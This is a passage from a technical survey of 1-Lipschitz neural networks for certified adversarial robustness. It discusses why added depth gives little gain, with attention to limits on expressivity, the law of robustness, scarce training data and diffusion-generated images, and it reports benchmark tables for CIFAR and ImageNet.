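| 10 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| 35 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

The new loss gave almost the same gain at every depth, and at 36/255 the 40-layer network still did worse than the 5-layer one.

Logit annealing did not make depth useful either. Lai and colleagues used it to train LipConvnets with 5 to 20 layers and three initial widths. On CIFAR-100, going from 5 to 20 layers added 0.3 to 0.6 points at 36/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, the change was between −0.2 and +0.1 points. They did not repeat these runs with plain cross-entropy, but the original SOC networks, trained without either remedy, gained about 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 over the same depths.

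Networks trained with GloRo are a further problem for this explanation, because training can change their logit scale. The CIFAR-10 network of Leino and colleagues had a computed Lipschitz constant of 15.8, which has the same effect on softmax as a temperature of about 0.06 in a 1-Lipschitz network. LiResNet's logit scale could also change during training, and its EMMA loss took the certified radius into account, yet six times as many blocks added only 1.4 points on CIFAR-10. The early BCOP and Cayley networks used a hinge loss with a fixed margin target, so the mismatch with cross-entropy does not apply to them either.

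None of these experiments shows that the right loss restores gains from depth. A fairer test would tune the loss separately at each depth, as Béthune and colleagues advise, since deeper networks may need a different temperature or offset. They compared networks of different widths this way, but not networks of different depths.

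## Fourth explanation: limited expressivity

The fourth explanation is that 1-Lipschitz networks cannot represent the function they should learn, a problem that no loss function can fix. The architecture may be unable to represent some 1-Lipschitz functions at any size, in which case the remedy is a better activation or block. Alternatively, robust classification may need larger networks, with more parameters than researchers have used.

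### The absolute value

The usual example of an architectural limit is the function |x|, which is 1-Lipschitz and has a single kink. An ordinary ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2, and the layer that adds the two values can stretch them by √2 again. Dividing each layer by √2 makes both 1-Lipschitz but reduces the output to |x|/2.

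No other weights do better with one pair of layers. If the output is k·|x|, its slope jumps by 2k at zero. A hidden unit that switches on or off there contributes c·|a| to the jump, where a is its incoming weight and c its outgoing weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these contributions add up to at most the product of the two layers' norms, which is 1. So k is at most ½.

More ReLU layers can bring the slope closer to 1. For example, a network can place the line in a plane and turn its left half by 9 degrees in each layer. An orthogonal matrix rotates the plane until one coordinate is slightly negative along the whole left half, and ReLU sets that coordinate to zero. A large bias keeps the other coordinate's unit active. Each turn shortens the left half by 1.2%. After 20 layers, the left half has turned by 180 degrees and lies on top of the right half, with a slope of 0.78. With 100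 turns of 1.8 degrees, the slope is 0.95. The slope never reaches 1 because a ReLU network with constrained weights cannot keep its full gradient unless it is linear.

With MaxMin, a network can compute |x| exactly in only one step. The first layer maps x to (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin sorts the pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the last layer takes the difference and divides it by √2 to get |x|.

A single residual layer can also compute |x|, up to sign. With one channel and a weight of 1, the convex potential layer is x − 2·ReLU(x). An input of 3 gives 3 − 6 = −3, and an input of −3 gives −3 − 0 = −3, so the layer computes −|x|, and the next layer can flip the sign. The limit of |x|/2 therefore comes from the position of the ReLUs in the network, not from ReLU itself.

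### A function that defeats MaxMin

Prach and Lampert found a function that MaxMin networks cannot represent either. Their N-function equals x + 1 up to −½, −x between −½ and ½, and x − 1 from ½ onward, so its slope is 1, then −1, then 1.

The proof uses the fact that MaxMin can be written as an absolute value between two rotations. Rotating a pair (x, y) to ((x+y)/√2, (x−y)/√2), taking the absolute value of the second coordinate and rotating back sorts the pair. The absolute value folds its input at zero. Everything before the first unit that folds its input is linear, so that unit receives θx + b for some nonzero θ and folds the line at the point x₀ where this value is zero. Two inputs on opposite sides of x₀, each δ/2 away, therefore give the unit the same output. The distance between their hidden representations is at most √(1−θ²)·δ, and no later 1-Lipschitz layer can increase it. But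 when δ is large, the N-function rises by δ − 2 between these inputs. For any fixed θ, this rise exceeds √(1−θ²)·δ once δ is large enough, which is a contradiction.

The argument works only if inputs can be arbitrarily far apart, but pixel values are bounded. Between −3 and 3, the same inequality would still allow a fold at ½ with θ as high as 0.8. For this interval, Prach and Lampert rely on an experiment in which they trained networks with three dense layers of width 40 on 1,000 points. After 1,000 epochs, the ReLU, MaxMin and absolute-value networks were still visibly wrong. These errors could be due to training as much as to limited expressivity.

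Their remedy, the N-activation, has the same three slopes, but training can move the two kinks. Networks of width 2 with this activation can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function of one variable, and a function with k kinks takes k + 5 linear layers. Prach and Lampert then compared the N-activation with MaxMin in image classifiers built from three types of layer. The table shows certified accuracy (%) at 36/255, with MaxMin first and the N-activation second.

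| Dataset | AOL | Convex potential | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.6 / 60.7 | 62.2 / 63.0 | 62.3 / 62.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.4 / 30.6 | 31.1 / 31.2 | 31.2 / 30.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.8 / 20.9 | 19.0 / 19.3 | 17.2 / 18.1 |

The average gain is 0.2 points, which is less than the sampling error of a single accuracy figure. The activation's starting values mattered far more. In the AOL network on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 60.7% when the N-activation started as an imitation of MaxMin, 56.8% when its kinks started at random and 51.2% when it started as the identity. All three networks can represent the same functions. Prach and Lampert conclude that the missing expressivity is not that important in practice.

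They also point out that Householder activations are MaxMin with rotations before and after, so the two kinds of network represent the same functions. Expressivity can therefore hardly explain why Householder activations helped deep SOC networks. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves stronger impossibility results, but mainly for ℓ∞ perturbations, which are measured by the largest change to any single pixel value.

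### Corners in the decision boundary

ReLU, MaxMin and the N-activation all produce piecewise linear networks. Leino (2023) argues in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that this hurts certification even when the decision boundary is ideal. The points at distance ε from a straight boundary form a straight line, but around a corner they form an arc. A Lipschitz certificate covers the points where the margin exceeds a fixed value. In a piecewise linear network, the edge of that region is piecewise linear too, so it cannot follow the arc exactly.

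Leino's example is a boundary in the plane that separates the points with two negative coordinates from all others. The function max(x₁, x₂) is 1-Lipschitz and changes sign on this boundary. The point (0.8ε, 0.8ε) is 1.13ε from the corner, which is the nearest boundary point, so it is robust at radius ε. But the function's value there is 0.8ε, so the point is not certified. In the square of side ε next to the corner, 21% of the area is robust but uncertified. Where ten such boundaries meet in ten dimensions, Leino's formula gives a share of 99.75%.

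A network can approximate the arc with many short straight pieces, but this takes extra units. Leino placed training points at exactly distance ε around the corner. Two hidden units are enough for an ideal boundary, but a network with 20 units still left some points uncertified, and it took 200 units to certify nearly all of them.

Lipschitz certificates do not themselves cause this limit. For any decision boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce, some Lipschitz function has the same boundary and certifies every robust point. Leino and colleagues proved this for a finite set of points, and Leino extended the proof to all robust points. Leino therefore recommends smooth activations that still preserve the gradient norm, and notes that randomized smoothing, which produces curved boundaries, certified more images than deterministic methods did at the time. This is weak support, because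 randomized smoothing differs from deterministic methods in many other ways.

Nobody has shown how much certified accuracy real image classifiers lose at corners, and the loss would be hard to detect. In Leino's experiment, networks with too few units made the corner blunter, which brought the certified region closer to the robust one but moved the boundary to a worse place. Such a loss appears as misclassified images, not as robust images without a certificate. The small gap that Tobler and colleagues found on MNIST between certified predictions and those that survived attacks therefore does not rule out a loss at corners.

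### What residual networks can approximate

In *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb prove that residual networks have no such gap for functions with a single output. Their block is x − τWᵀReLU(Wx+b), where W has no singular value above 1 and τ lies between 0 and 2. An affine map Q comes before the blocks, and the output is a weighted sum of the final values, with a weight vector of length 1. For any 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded region and any positive tolerance, some 1-Lipschitz network of this kind stays within the tolerance of the function at every point of the region, provided that both depth and width may grow.

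One of their two proofs builds the network explicitly. Every continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions. The N-function, for example, is the maximum of x − 1 and min(x + 1, −x). The map Q computes all the linear pieces in parallel. A block with W = (−1/√2, 1/√2) and τ = 2 then replaces two values with their maximum and minimum, as MaxMin does. Two such blocks produce the N-function. Piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily well, which completes the proof.

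This does not contradict the result about MaxMin, because the theorem does not limit the norm of Q. For the N-function, Q turns x into (x + 1, −x, x − 1), which stretches distances by √3. The network as a whole is 1-Lipschitz, but the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants is about 1.73, and a certificate based on that product would be 42% too small. Murari and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover networks in which Q has norm 1, the usual design.

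A second theorem removes this problem and fixes the width at d + 3, where d is the number of input values. Of these slots, d hold a copy of the input and three hold intermediate results. Linear maps between the blocks use the copy to compute one new linear piece at a time. The weights in each row of these maps are small enough that every slot remains a 1-Lipschitz function of the input, though the vector of all slots may not be.

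For CIFAR-10, the construction requires a width of 3,075 values, compared with 65,536 in the backbone of a 256-channel LiResNet. The depth requirement is harder to meet, because the construction adds a block for each additional linear piece. In theory, depth alone can provide all the expressivity a scalar function needs.

Both theorems cover only scalar outputs, while a classifier has one logit per class. Brau and colleagues describe the general case with several outputs as open. This is a less serious problem for certification, because one could train a separate scalar network for each class to output the distance to the edge of that class's region, positive inside and negative outside. The gap between two logits could then change by up to 2 per unit of distance instead of √2, but at a distance r from the boundary it would be at least 2r, so the certificate would still be exact. The drawback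 is that every class would need its own network.

More importantly, the theorems do not give the number of layers needed for a given approximation accuracy, and they do not address training. Brau and colleagues take the theorems as evidence that the residual term is sufficient for expressivity and not merely convenient for training. But the explicit construction uses the blocks only to sort pairs, which MaxMin can also do, so it gives no reason to expect residual networks to represent more than MaxMin networks with an equally free first layer.

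### The law of robustness

The claim about size rests on Bubeck and Sellke's 2021 result, the universal law of robustness. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a self-contained proof with explicit constants. Suppose a function with p parameters fits n noisy training points in d dimensions. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the law is:

Lipschitz constant ≥ η·√(n·d/p)

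Here η is the amount by which the training error falls below the noise level. A model needs about n parameters to pass through n points, and about n·d to do so with a Lipschitz constant of about 1.

The law assumes that the labels contain noise that the inputs do not explain, and that the function fits part of that noise. It also assumes that the parameters are bounded and that changing them slightly changes the function only slightly. Finally, it assumes that the training points are independent draws from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, which means that every Lipschitz function is nearly constant on it. More precisely, a function with Lipschitz constant K differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−d·t²/(2cK²)), where c is a constant of the distribution. Gaussian vectors with a typical length of 1 satisfy this with c = 1.

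A function with Lipschitz constant K typically varies by only about K/√d on such inputs. To fit the noise, it has to match n random fluctuations, and the probability that any one function does so by chance is roughly exp(−n·d·η²/K²). A family with p parameters contains on the order of exp(p) noticeably different functions, so we can expect one of them to fit the noise only if p is at least about n·d·η²/K². Solving for K gives the law.

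For CIFAR-10, n·d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The table compares n·d with the size of several networks.

| Dataset | n·d | Network | Parameters | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 154 million | Large BCOP | 2.5 million | 58.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 154 million | LiResNet, 6 blocks of 128 channels | 5 million | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 154 million | Largest Cayley network | 21 million | 61.4 |
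| CIFAR-10 | 154 million | Largest convex potential network | 236 million | 64.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.2 billion | Sandwich network | 39 million | 24.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.2 billion | Largest SLL network | 1.1 billion | 23.2 |
| ImageNet | 193 billion | LiResNet, 12 blocks of 588 channels | 86 million | 35.0 |

Most of these networks have far fewer than n·d parameters, which fits the claim that they were too small. On ImageNet, even the billion-parameter LipNeXt has only about 0.5% of n·d. But on CIFAR-10, a network above the n·d threshold had no higher certified accuracy than one with a thirtieth of that number, and on Tiny-ImageNet, the network that almost reached the threshold had lower certified accuracy than one with 3% of it. Designs differ in how well they use their parameters, so these results do not refute the law, but they suggest that n·d is a poor predictor of certified accuracy.

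### Why the number is only indicative

The 154 million figure depends on the scale of the inputs. The law assumes a length of about 1, whereas a CIFAR image with pixel values between 0 and 1 has a length of about 28. Shrinking the images to length 1 raises a network's Lipschitz constant from 1 to about 28. The required number of parameters falls with the square of that constant, to about 200,000, and every network in the table has more than that.

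The constants matter even more. Peter's version of the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant includes a factor of 1/512. With η and c both set to 1, the bound rules out a 1-Lipschitz fit to 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions only for families with fewer than about 150 parameters. Peter did not try to optimize the constants, so the true threshold may be much higher, but nobody has proved that a CIFAR-10 classifier needs 154 million parameters.

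Isoperimetry is also doubtful for photographs, which vary much more in some directions than in others. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a law for any distribution on a bounded region, but its bound is √(n/p), without the factor d. Keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 then takes about n parameters, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10. The paper also proves a bound of order n^(1/d) for any number of parameters, but for CIFAR-10 that expression is 1.004, so it imposes no real restriction.

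Other assumptions matter less. Peter extends the law to functions with several outputs and to mixtures of clusters with different isoperimetric constants. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that Das and colleagues extended the law from squared error to a family of losses that includes the common classification ones.

The role of noise is harder to dismiss, because the law is about fitting random errors in the labels, which a robust classifier doesn't need to do. For this reason, Prach and Lampert consider the law inapplicable to their work, which aims for high accuracy on new images rather than zero training loss. Peter describes a closer counterpart by von Berg and colleagues (2026), which bounds the average distance from the decision boundary for classifiers that fit all n points. The bound is of order p/(n√d), where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family. Keeping that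 distance at 1 would require p to be about n√d, which is 2.8 million for CIFAR-10.

Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness either. Peter cites Bombari and colleagues (2023), who studied two simplified models of neural networks. One became robust once its number of parameters, p, reached about n·d. The other, which trains only the last layer on top of random features, remained non-robust however many parameters it had.

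Both versions of the explanation also fit poorly with the effect of depth. Extra layers give a network more parameters and more linear pieces, so a network that lacked expressivity should improve as it gets deeper. LiResNet barely improved, and SOC and BCOP networks eventually got worse. Yet a 40-layer SOC network should be able to match a 20-layer one by making its extra layers near-identity maps.

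## Fifth explanation: too little training data

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that the main obstacle is the number of training images, rather than the network or its training loss as in the first four explanations. They point out that classifiers that are both accurate and robust must exist, because human vision is one. Their 1-Lipschitz networks can fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly but do much worse on new images. On this view, extra layers barely help because they cannot replace missing examples.

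### A rule that takes too many examples to learn

Prach and Lampert prove that a task can be easy to learn accurately but impossible to learn robustly from a training set of any given size. Each input in their construction has d values. The first d − 1 are +1 or −1 at random. An arbitrary rule φ assigns a label, also +1 or −1, to each of the 2^(d−1) possible combinations. The last value is that label multiplied by a tiny number δ, so its sign reveals the label.

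An ordinary classifier can label every input correctly using only the sign of the last value, which a linear function can read off. A robust classifier cannot rely on that value, because a perturbation of length δ can set it to zero, so it has to derive the label from the other values. In principle it can round each of them to +1 or −1 and look up φ, and no perturbation shorter than 1 would change the result.

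The difficulty is learning φ. Because the rule is arbitrary, the labels of some combinations don't help predict the labels of others, and a learner can only guess the label of a new one. For a training set of n examples, Prach and Lampert set d to log₂ n, rounded up, plus 7. With 50,000 examples, d is 23 and there are about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so the average robust accuracy over all possible rules is at most 50.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reaching 75% would take about 2.9 million random examples, and each additional input value doubles that number.

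This limit applies to every learning algorithm, so no choice of depth, width or loss can avoid it. But it is an average over all possible rules, and almost all of them have no more pattern than a table of coin tosses. The rule that assigns objects in photographs to classes surely has more pattern, and a network whose design suits that rule may need far fewer examples.

Earlier theory had found a smaller gap between the amounts of data needed for accuracy and for robustness. In a problem that Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues described in 2018, one training example is enough for an accurate classifier, while a robust one needs a number that grows roughly with the square root of d. Prach and Lampert show that this number can grow exponentially with d. They also prove that exponentially many examples are enough for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, at least when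 the perturbation limit applies to each input value separately.

### How far images resemble the construction

Prach and Lampert looked for similar features in CIFAR-10 using principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in the data and ranks them by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of the 3,072 components, then trained an ordinary convolutional network and a 1-Lipschitz one with convex potential layers on the resulting images. The table shows the results in percent.

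| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified on training images | 1-Lipschitz network, certified on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72 | 43 | 64 | 31 |
| 1–512 | 98 | 91 | 89 | 61 |
| 513–3,072 | 2 | 85 | 9 | 9 |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74 | 86 | 65 | 35 |
| All | 100 | 94 | 93 | 62 |

Components 513 to 3,072 behave like the last value in the construction. They contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network can classify 85% of test images correctly from them, while the 1-Lipschitz network does no better than guessing. The first 16 components behave more like the random values. Both networks can fit the training images from them but generalize poorly to test images. When Prach and Lampert combined the two groups, ordinary accuracy was 86% and certified accuracy only 35%.

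CIFAR-10 differs from the construction in the components in between. With only components 1 to 512, certified accuracy was 61%, almost as high as with all of them. CIFAR-10 therefore has robust features that a network can learn from 50,000 images, whereas the construction has none. Prach and Lampert had to remove those features to make the dataset behave like their construction.

Small magnitude also explains only part of the result. The last 1,024 components contain 0.02% of the variance, yet an ordinary network still reached 39% accuracy with them. An estimate from typical pixel values puts the distance between two images in these components at only about 0.3. Given the cap on margins, few pairs of images from different classes could be that close and both have certificates at 36/255. In components 513 to 3,072, however, the same estimate gives a distance of about 2.8, which is much more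 than the certificates require. The 1-Lipschitz network may have failed there because differences between classes account for only a small part of that distance.

### Certified accuracy and the number of real images

Prach and Lampert then measured the effect of dataset size directly by training on subsets of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST. When they made the training set k times smaller, they trained for k times as many epochs to keep computation the same. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points.

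Together, the three datasets suggest that certified accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as the number of training images grows. With very few images, it stays near chance, as it did at first on CIFAR-100. It then rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of images doubles, and flattens as it approaches 100%, as on MNIST.

Adding images has a much larger effect than adding depth. At five points per doubling, six times as many images add about 13 points, while six times as many blocks added only 1.4 points to LiResNet on CIFAR-10. More training on the same images helped much less than adding images, and its benefit levelled off.

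The architecture made surprisingly little difference. After long training, an eight-layer dense network did about as well as a network with 15 convolutional layers, even though it had no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, which is very useful in ordinary image classification.

Prach and Lampert also trained one architecture with different values of one loss parameter. One value gave 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy, and another gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. This supports Béthune and colleagues' argument that the Lipschitz constraint itself does not make classifiers inaccurate. But no value gave both high clean accuracy and high certified accuracy, so the experiment does not show that the architecture would be good enough with more data.

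Prach and Lampert suggest that each doubling of the training data adds a similar amount of certified accuracy because the distance from a test image to its nearest training image shrinks slowly. They estimate that this distance is proportional to n^(−1/28), where n is the number of training images, so it falls by about 2.4% per doubling. If certified accuracy improves in step with that fall, each doubling brings roughly the same gain. Bringing the typical nearest neighbour to within a distance of 1 would take about 10³¹ images.

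Real networks do much better than a nearest-neighbour program, so they should need far fewer images. Extending the five-point rule from 62% gives 90% certified accuracy at about 2.4 million real images. This estimate is rough, because the CIFAR-10 training set has only 50,000 images, and probably optimistic, because the curve has to flatten eventually.

### Adding generated images

Researchers have tried to make up for the missing images with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into new images like those they were trained on. In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data* (2024), Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues added between 50,000 and 10 million generated images to the training data. The images came from a diffusion model that Zekai Wang and colleagues had trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Each epoch used 15,000 real and 35,000 generated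 images, so a larger generated set added variety without extra computation.

The experiments used LOT networks and LiResNets trained with GloRo, which the paper calls GloroNets. The LOT sizes differ in depth. Among the GloRo networks, extra-small, small and medium differ only in depth, and large is twice as wide as medium. The table shows certified accuracy in percent after the longest training, which was 600 epochs for LOT and 2,400 for GloRo.

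| Network | Depth and width | No generated images | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT small | 10 layers | 63.81 | 67.75 | 68.00 | 68.07 |
| LOT medium | 20 layers | 63.63 | 68.44 | 68.66 | 68.52 |
| LOT large | 40 layers | 64.39 | 68.93 | 69.05 | 69.03 |
| GloRo extra-small | 6 blocks of 128 channels | 64.14 | 66.53 | 66.34 | 66.60 |
| GloRo small | 12 blocks of 128 channels | 64.79 | 67.07 | 66.85 | 66.97 |
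| GloRo medium | 18 blocks of 128 channels | 64.87 | 67.39 | 67.44 | 67.56 |
| GloRo large | 18 blocks of 256 channels | 65.21 | 68.05 | 68.12 | 68.11 |

Generated images added 4.3 to 5.0 points to LOT and 2.3 to 2.9 points to GloRo. On CIFAR-100, where Altstidl and colleagues did not extend the training, the large LOT network rose from 32.9% to 36.6% and the large GloRo network from 36.4% to 38.9%.

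Longer training mattered mainly in combination with generated images. The next table shows the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for training lengths of 200, 400 and 600 epochs with LOT, and 800, 1,600 and 2,400 epochs with GloRo.

| Network | Generated images | Shortest | Twice as long | Three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT large | No | 64.53 | 64.47 | 64.39 |
| LOT large | Yes | 67.58 | 68.66 | 69.05 |
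| GloRo extra-small | No | 63.44 | 63.79 | 64.14 |
| GloRo extra-small | Yes | 65.57 | 66.48 | 66.60 |
| GloRo large | No | 65.09 | 65.16 | 65.21 |
| GloRo large | Yes | 67.06 | 67.67 | 68.12 |

Altstidl and colleagues link the gains to the generalization gap, which is clean accuracy on the training images minus clean accuracy on the test images. The more the generated images narrowed this gap, the more certified accuracy rose. The slope of this relationship was similar for most designs, but the same narrowing came with larger gains in some designs than in others. Some of the correlation is automatic, because higher clean accuracy on the test images narrows the gap and usually raises certified accuracy too.

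Their results for SortNet, a network that Zhang and colleagues designed for ℓ∞ perturbations, are more informative. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a common way to reduce a large gap. Without generated images, removing dropout widened SortNet's gap from 4.2 to 12.9 points and lowered certified accuracy from 39.7% to 37.4%. With generated images, certified accuracy was slightly higher without dropout (41.7% against 41.3%), apparently because the images served the same purpose.

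With generated images, 698 test images newly counted towards the large LOT network's certified accuracy and 246 no longer did. The earlier network had already classified 573 of the 698 correctly, but with too small a margin. Other images went from misclassified to correct without a certificate, so the share of correct predictions with a certificate rose only from 84% to 85%.

### Why generated images stop helping

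Certified accuracy rose with the number of generated images up to about 1 million, then levelled off at every network size. In the longest runs, using 5 or 10 million images added at most 0.3 points over using 1 million. Altstidl and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and they report that a different random seed or a small change in settings can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that 1 million images were usually not optimal, but the differences are too small to support that. Brau and colleagues cite the work as evidence that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated images, which is true only up to about 1 million.

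Too little training time does not explain the plateau, at least for GloRo. A run of 2,400 epochs uses 84 million generated images, counting repeats, which is enough to train on each of 10 million images about eight times.

Adding 1 million images to the original 50,000 amounts to 4.4 doublings. At five points per doubling, that would add about 22 points if the images were real and the curve did not flatten. The generated images added no more than one doubling of real images would. In the *Recipe* paper, Hu and colleagues gained about nine points by using three generated images for every real one, which is still less than two doublings of real images would add.

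One possible reason is that the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 images, so everything it produces comes from those images and the assumptions built into its design. Training on more generated images teaches the classifier more about the diffusion model's distribution, including its errors, but nothing new about real cats and lorries. Certified accuracy should then level off once the classifier has learned that distribution.

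No published experiment appears to have tested this directly for certified accuracy. A good test would compare equal numbers of new real images and generated ones, or vary how many real images the diffusion model learns from while keeping the classifier's real images the same. Researchers have run experiments of this kind for ordinary accuracy:

- In *Beyond Real Data* (2025), the diffusion model learned from CIFAR-10 images that the classifier never saw. Accuracy rose with more generated images when the generated distribution was close to the real one.
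- *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) compares extra real images with generated ones, using diffusion models that learned from as little as 1% or as much as all of the CIFAR-10 training set.
- *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) examines generators that learn only from the classifier's own training set. Adding their images raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. They helped most when classifiers could detect little difference between real and generated images.

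The closest evidence on certified accuracy comes from *Recipe*, which compared two diffusion models trained on the same images. The better model's images were statistically much closer to real ones, but they raised certified accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 to 0.9 on CIFAR-100. *Recipe* also used a classifier that had learned from 940 million outside images to remove the 20% of generated images least likely to match their intended labels. This added 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and just over one point on CIFAR-100. Better images therefore help, but neither change added as much information as a larger real dataset would.

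Results from other defences suggest that the generator is not the whole explanation. Adversarial training is an empirical defence that trains a network on attacked images. Sven Gowal and colleagues gained about 2.5 points with it by going from 1 million to 100 million generated images, even though their generator was also trained only on the original training set. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks gained less and less as the number of generated images increased to 1 million, while their estimate for randomized smoothing kept rising. The images evidently contained useful information that the 1-Lipschitz networks did not learn.

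Prach and Lampert suspect that their networks were too small to benefit fully, and that lower image quality may also have contributed. Altstidl and colleagues point to a result by Béthune and colleagues that the training loss of a 1-Lipschitz network approaches its loss on new images as the training set grows. Once the two losses are close, more data helps little. But this result applies to new images from the same distribution as the training set, and most of the images in these runs were generated. Errors in the generated images could therefore still limit accuracy on real ones.

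Hu and colleagues explain the benefit of generated images differently. They argue that these images are easier to classify on average, so the network uses less of its limited capacity on outliers and ambiguous images. This would explain how images without new information can help. It does not easily explain why variety mattered up to 1 million images, since Altstidl and colleagues always used the same proportion of generated images.

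### Whether more data makes depth useful

If depth helps so little because training data is scarce, extra layers should help more when generated images are added. In runs by Altstidl and colleagues, going from 6 to 18 blocks of 128 channels added 0.7 points to GloRo without generated images and 1.0 with them. For LOT, going from 10 to 40 layers added 0.6 points without them and 1.0 with them. Depth helped more with generated images in both comparisons, but the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

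Much larger networks seem to need the additional images. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt beyond 256 million parameters without generated images, clean accuracy rose but certified accuracy fell. With generated images, doubling the network to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy from 79.2% to 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.2% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100. The plateau at 1 million images therefore does not mean that larger networks have stopped improving. But both networks have 32 blocks, so the gain came from width.

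## Whether depth or width helps more

A network's parameter count grows roughly as L·W², so a fair comparison would be between doubling the width and quadrupling the depth. Few experiments match parameter counts. In LiResNet, for example, going from 12 to 36 blocks and going from 256 to 512 channels each added 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, but the wider network has a third more backbone parameters than the deeper one.

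### Width on a fixed time budget

In *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of width with seven types of layer. Their CIFAR-10 networks all have 26 convolutional layers and one dense layer. The four sizes start with 16, 32, 64 or 128 channels and have about 1.6, 6.3, 25 and 100 million parameters. Each network trained for a fixed time of 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 graphics card, rather than for a fixed number of epochs. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, after 24 hours of training except in the last column.

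| Layer | 1.6 million | 6.3 million | 25 million | 100 million | 100 million, after 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 59.1 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 61.5 | 59.0 |
| BCOP | 58.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| Convex potential | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.1 | 65.2 | 64.5 |
| Cayley | 59.5 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 60.1 | 57.0 |
| LOT | 63.4 | 64.6 | 58.7 | out of memory | out of memory |
| SLL | 61.0 | 62.0 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 60.0 |
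| SOC | 61.3 | 62.9 | 66.3 | 65.4 | 60.8 |

Excluding LOT, the first doubling of width added 1.4 points on average, the second added 1.1, and the third made no difference. But the largest networks had probably not finished training. They gained 2.5 points on average when training time increased from 10 to 24 hours, compared with 0.6 for the networks with 25 million parameters. In two hours, the smallest SOC network completed 371 epochs, the largest SOC network 77, and the largest Cayley network only 17.

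The best size also grew with training time. After 2 hours, the largest network was not the best for any of the seven layer types, but after 24 hours it was the best for three. Prach and colleagues chose learning rates from two-hour trial runs, so these rates may have suited the large networks poorly. Their results are a good guide to which size to train in a given time, but probably understate the benefit of width. They kept the depth constant, and their *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024) lists depth as a question for future work.

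### BRONet

Lai and colleagues introduced BRONet in the same paper as the logit annealing loss. Its block reflector (BRO) layer multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix built from an unconstrained matrix V:

I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

The product V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the subspace that the columns of V span. The layer subtracts this projection from the vector twice, which reverses the part inside the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. With a single column, this is a Householder reflection. If V were square, the layer would reverse every vector whatever the weights, so V must have fewer columns than rows. In the main networks, V has half as many columns as rows, which halves the number of parameters.

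For convolutions, Lai and colleagues apply a Fourier transform, as Trockman and Kolter did, and use a separate reflector at each frequency. The formula needs one matrix inverse, whereas LOT approximates a matrix square root step by step and SOC cuts off an infinite series. However, the matrix is always symmetric, so one layer cannot produce every orthogonal map. For example, rotating a plane by 45 degrees takes two layers.

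BRONet keeps LiResNet's overall layout. On CIFAR-10, going from 37 to 68 million parameters raised its certified accuracy from 69.7% to 70.6%, and on CIFAR-100 only from 40.1% to 40.2%. On ImageNet, a BRONet with 86 million parameters reached 37.6%, compared with 35.3% for a LiResNet with 98 million. Changing the loss accounted for 1.3 points of that gain, replacing a learned downsampling layer with length-based pooling for 0.5, and the new BRO layers for the last 0.5. With 2 million generated images, BRONet reached 40.7%.

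Lai and colleagues also put other layers into the LiResNet layout and trained these networks with generated images. Memory limits restricted the Cayley network to 6 backbone layers, compared with 12 for the BRO network. Both have 68 million parameters, and on CIFAR-10 the Cayley network reached 77.7% and the BRO network 78.3%. A LOT network with just 2 backbone layers reached 76.4%. The layer types differ, so these results don't isolate the effect of depth, but the 2-layer network scored only about two points lower than the 12-layer one.

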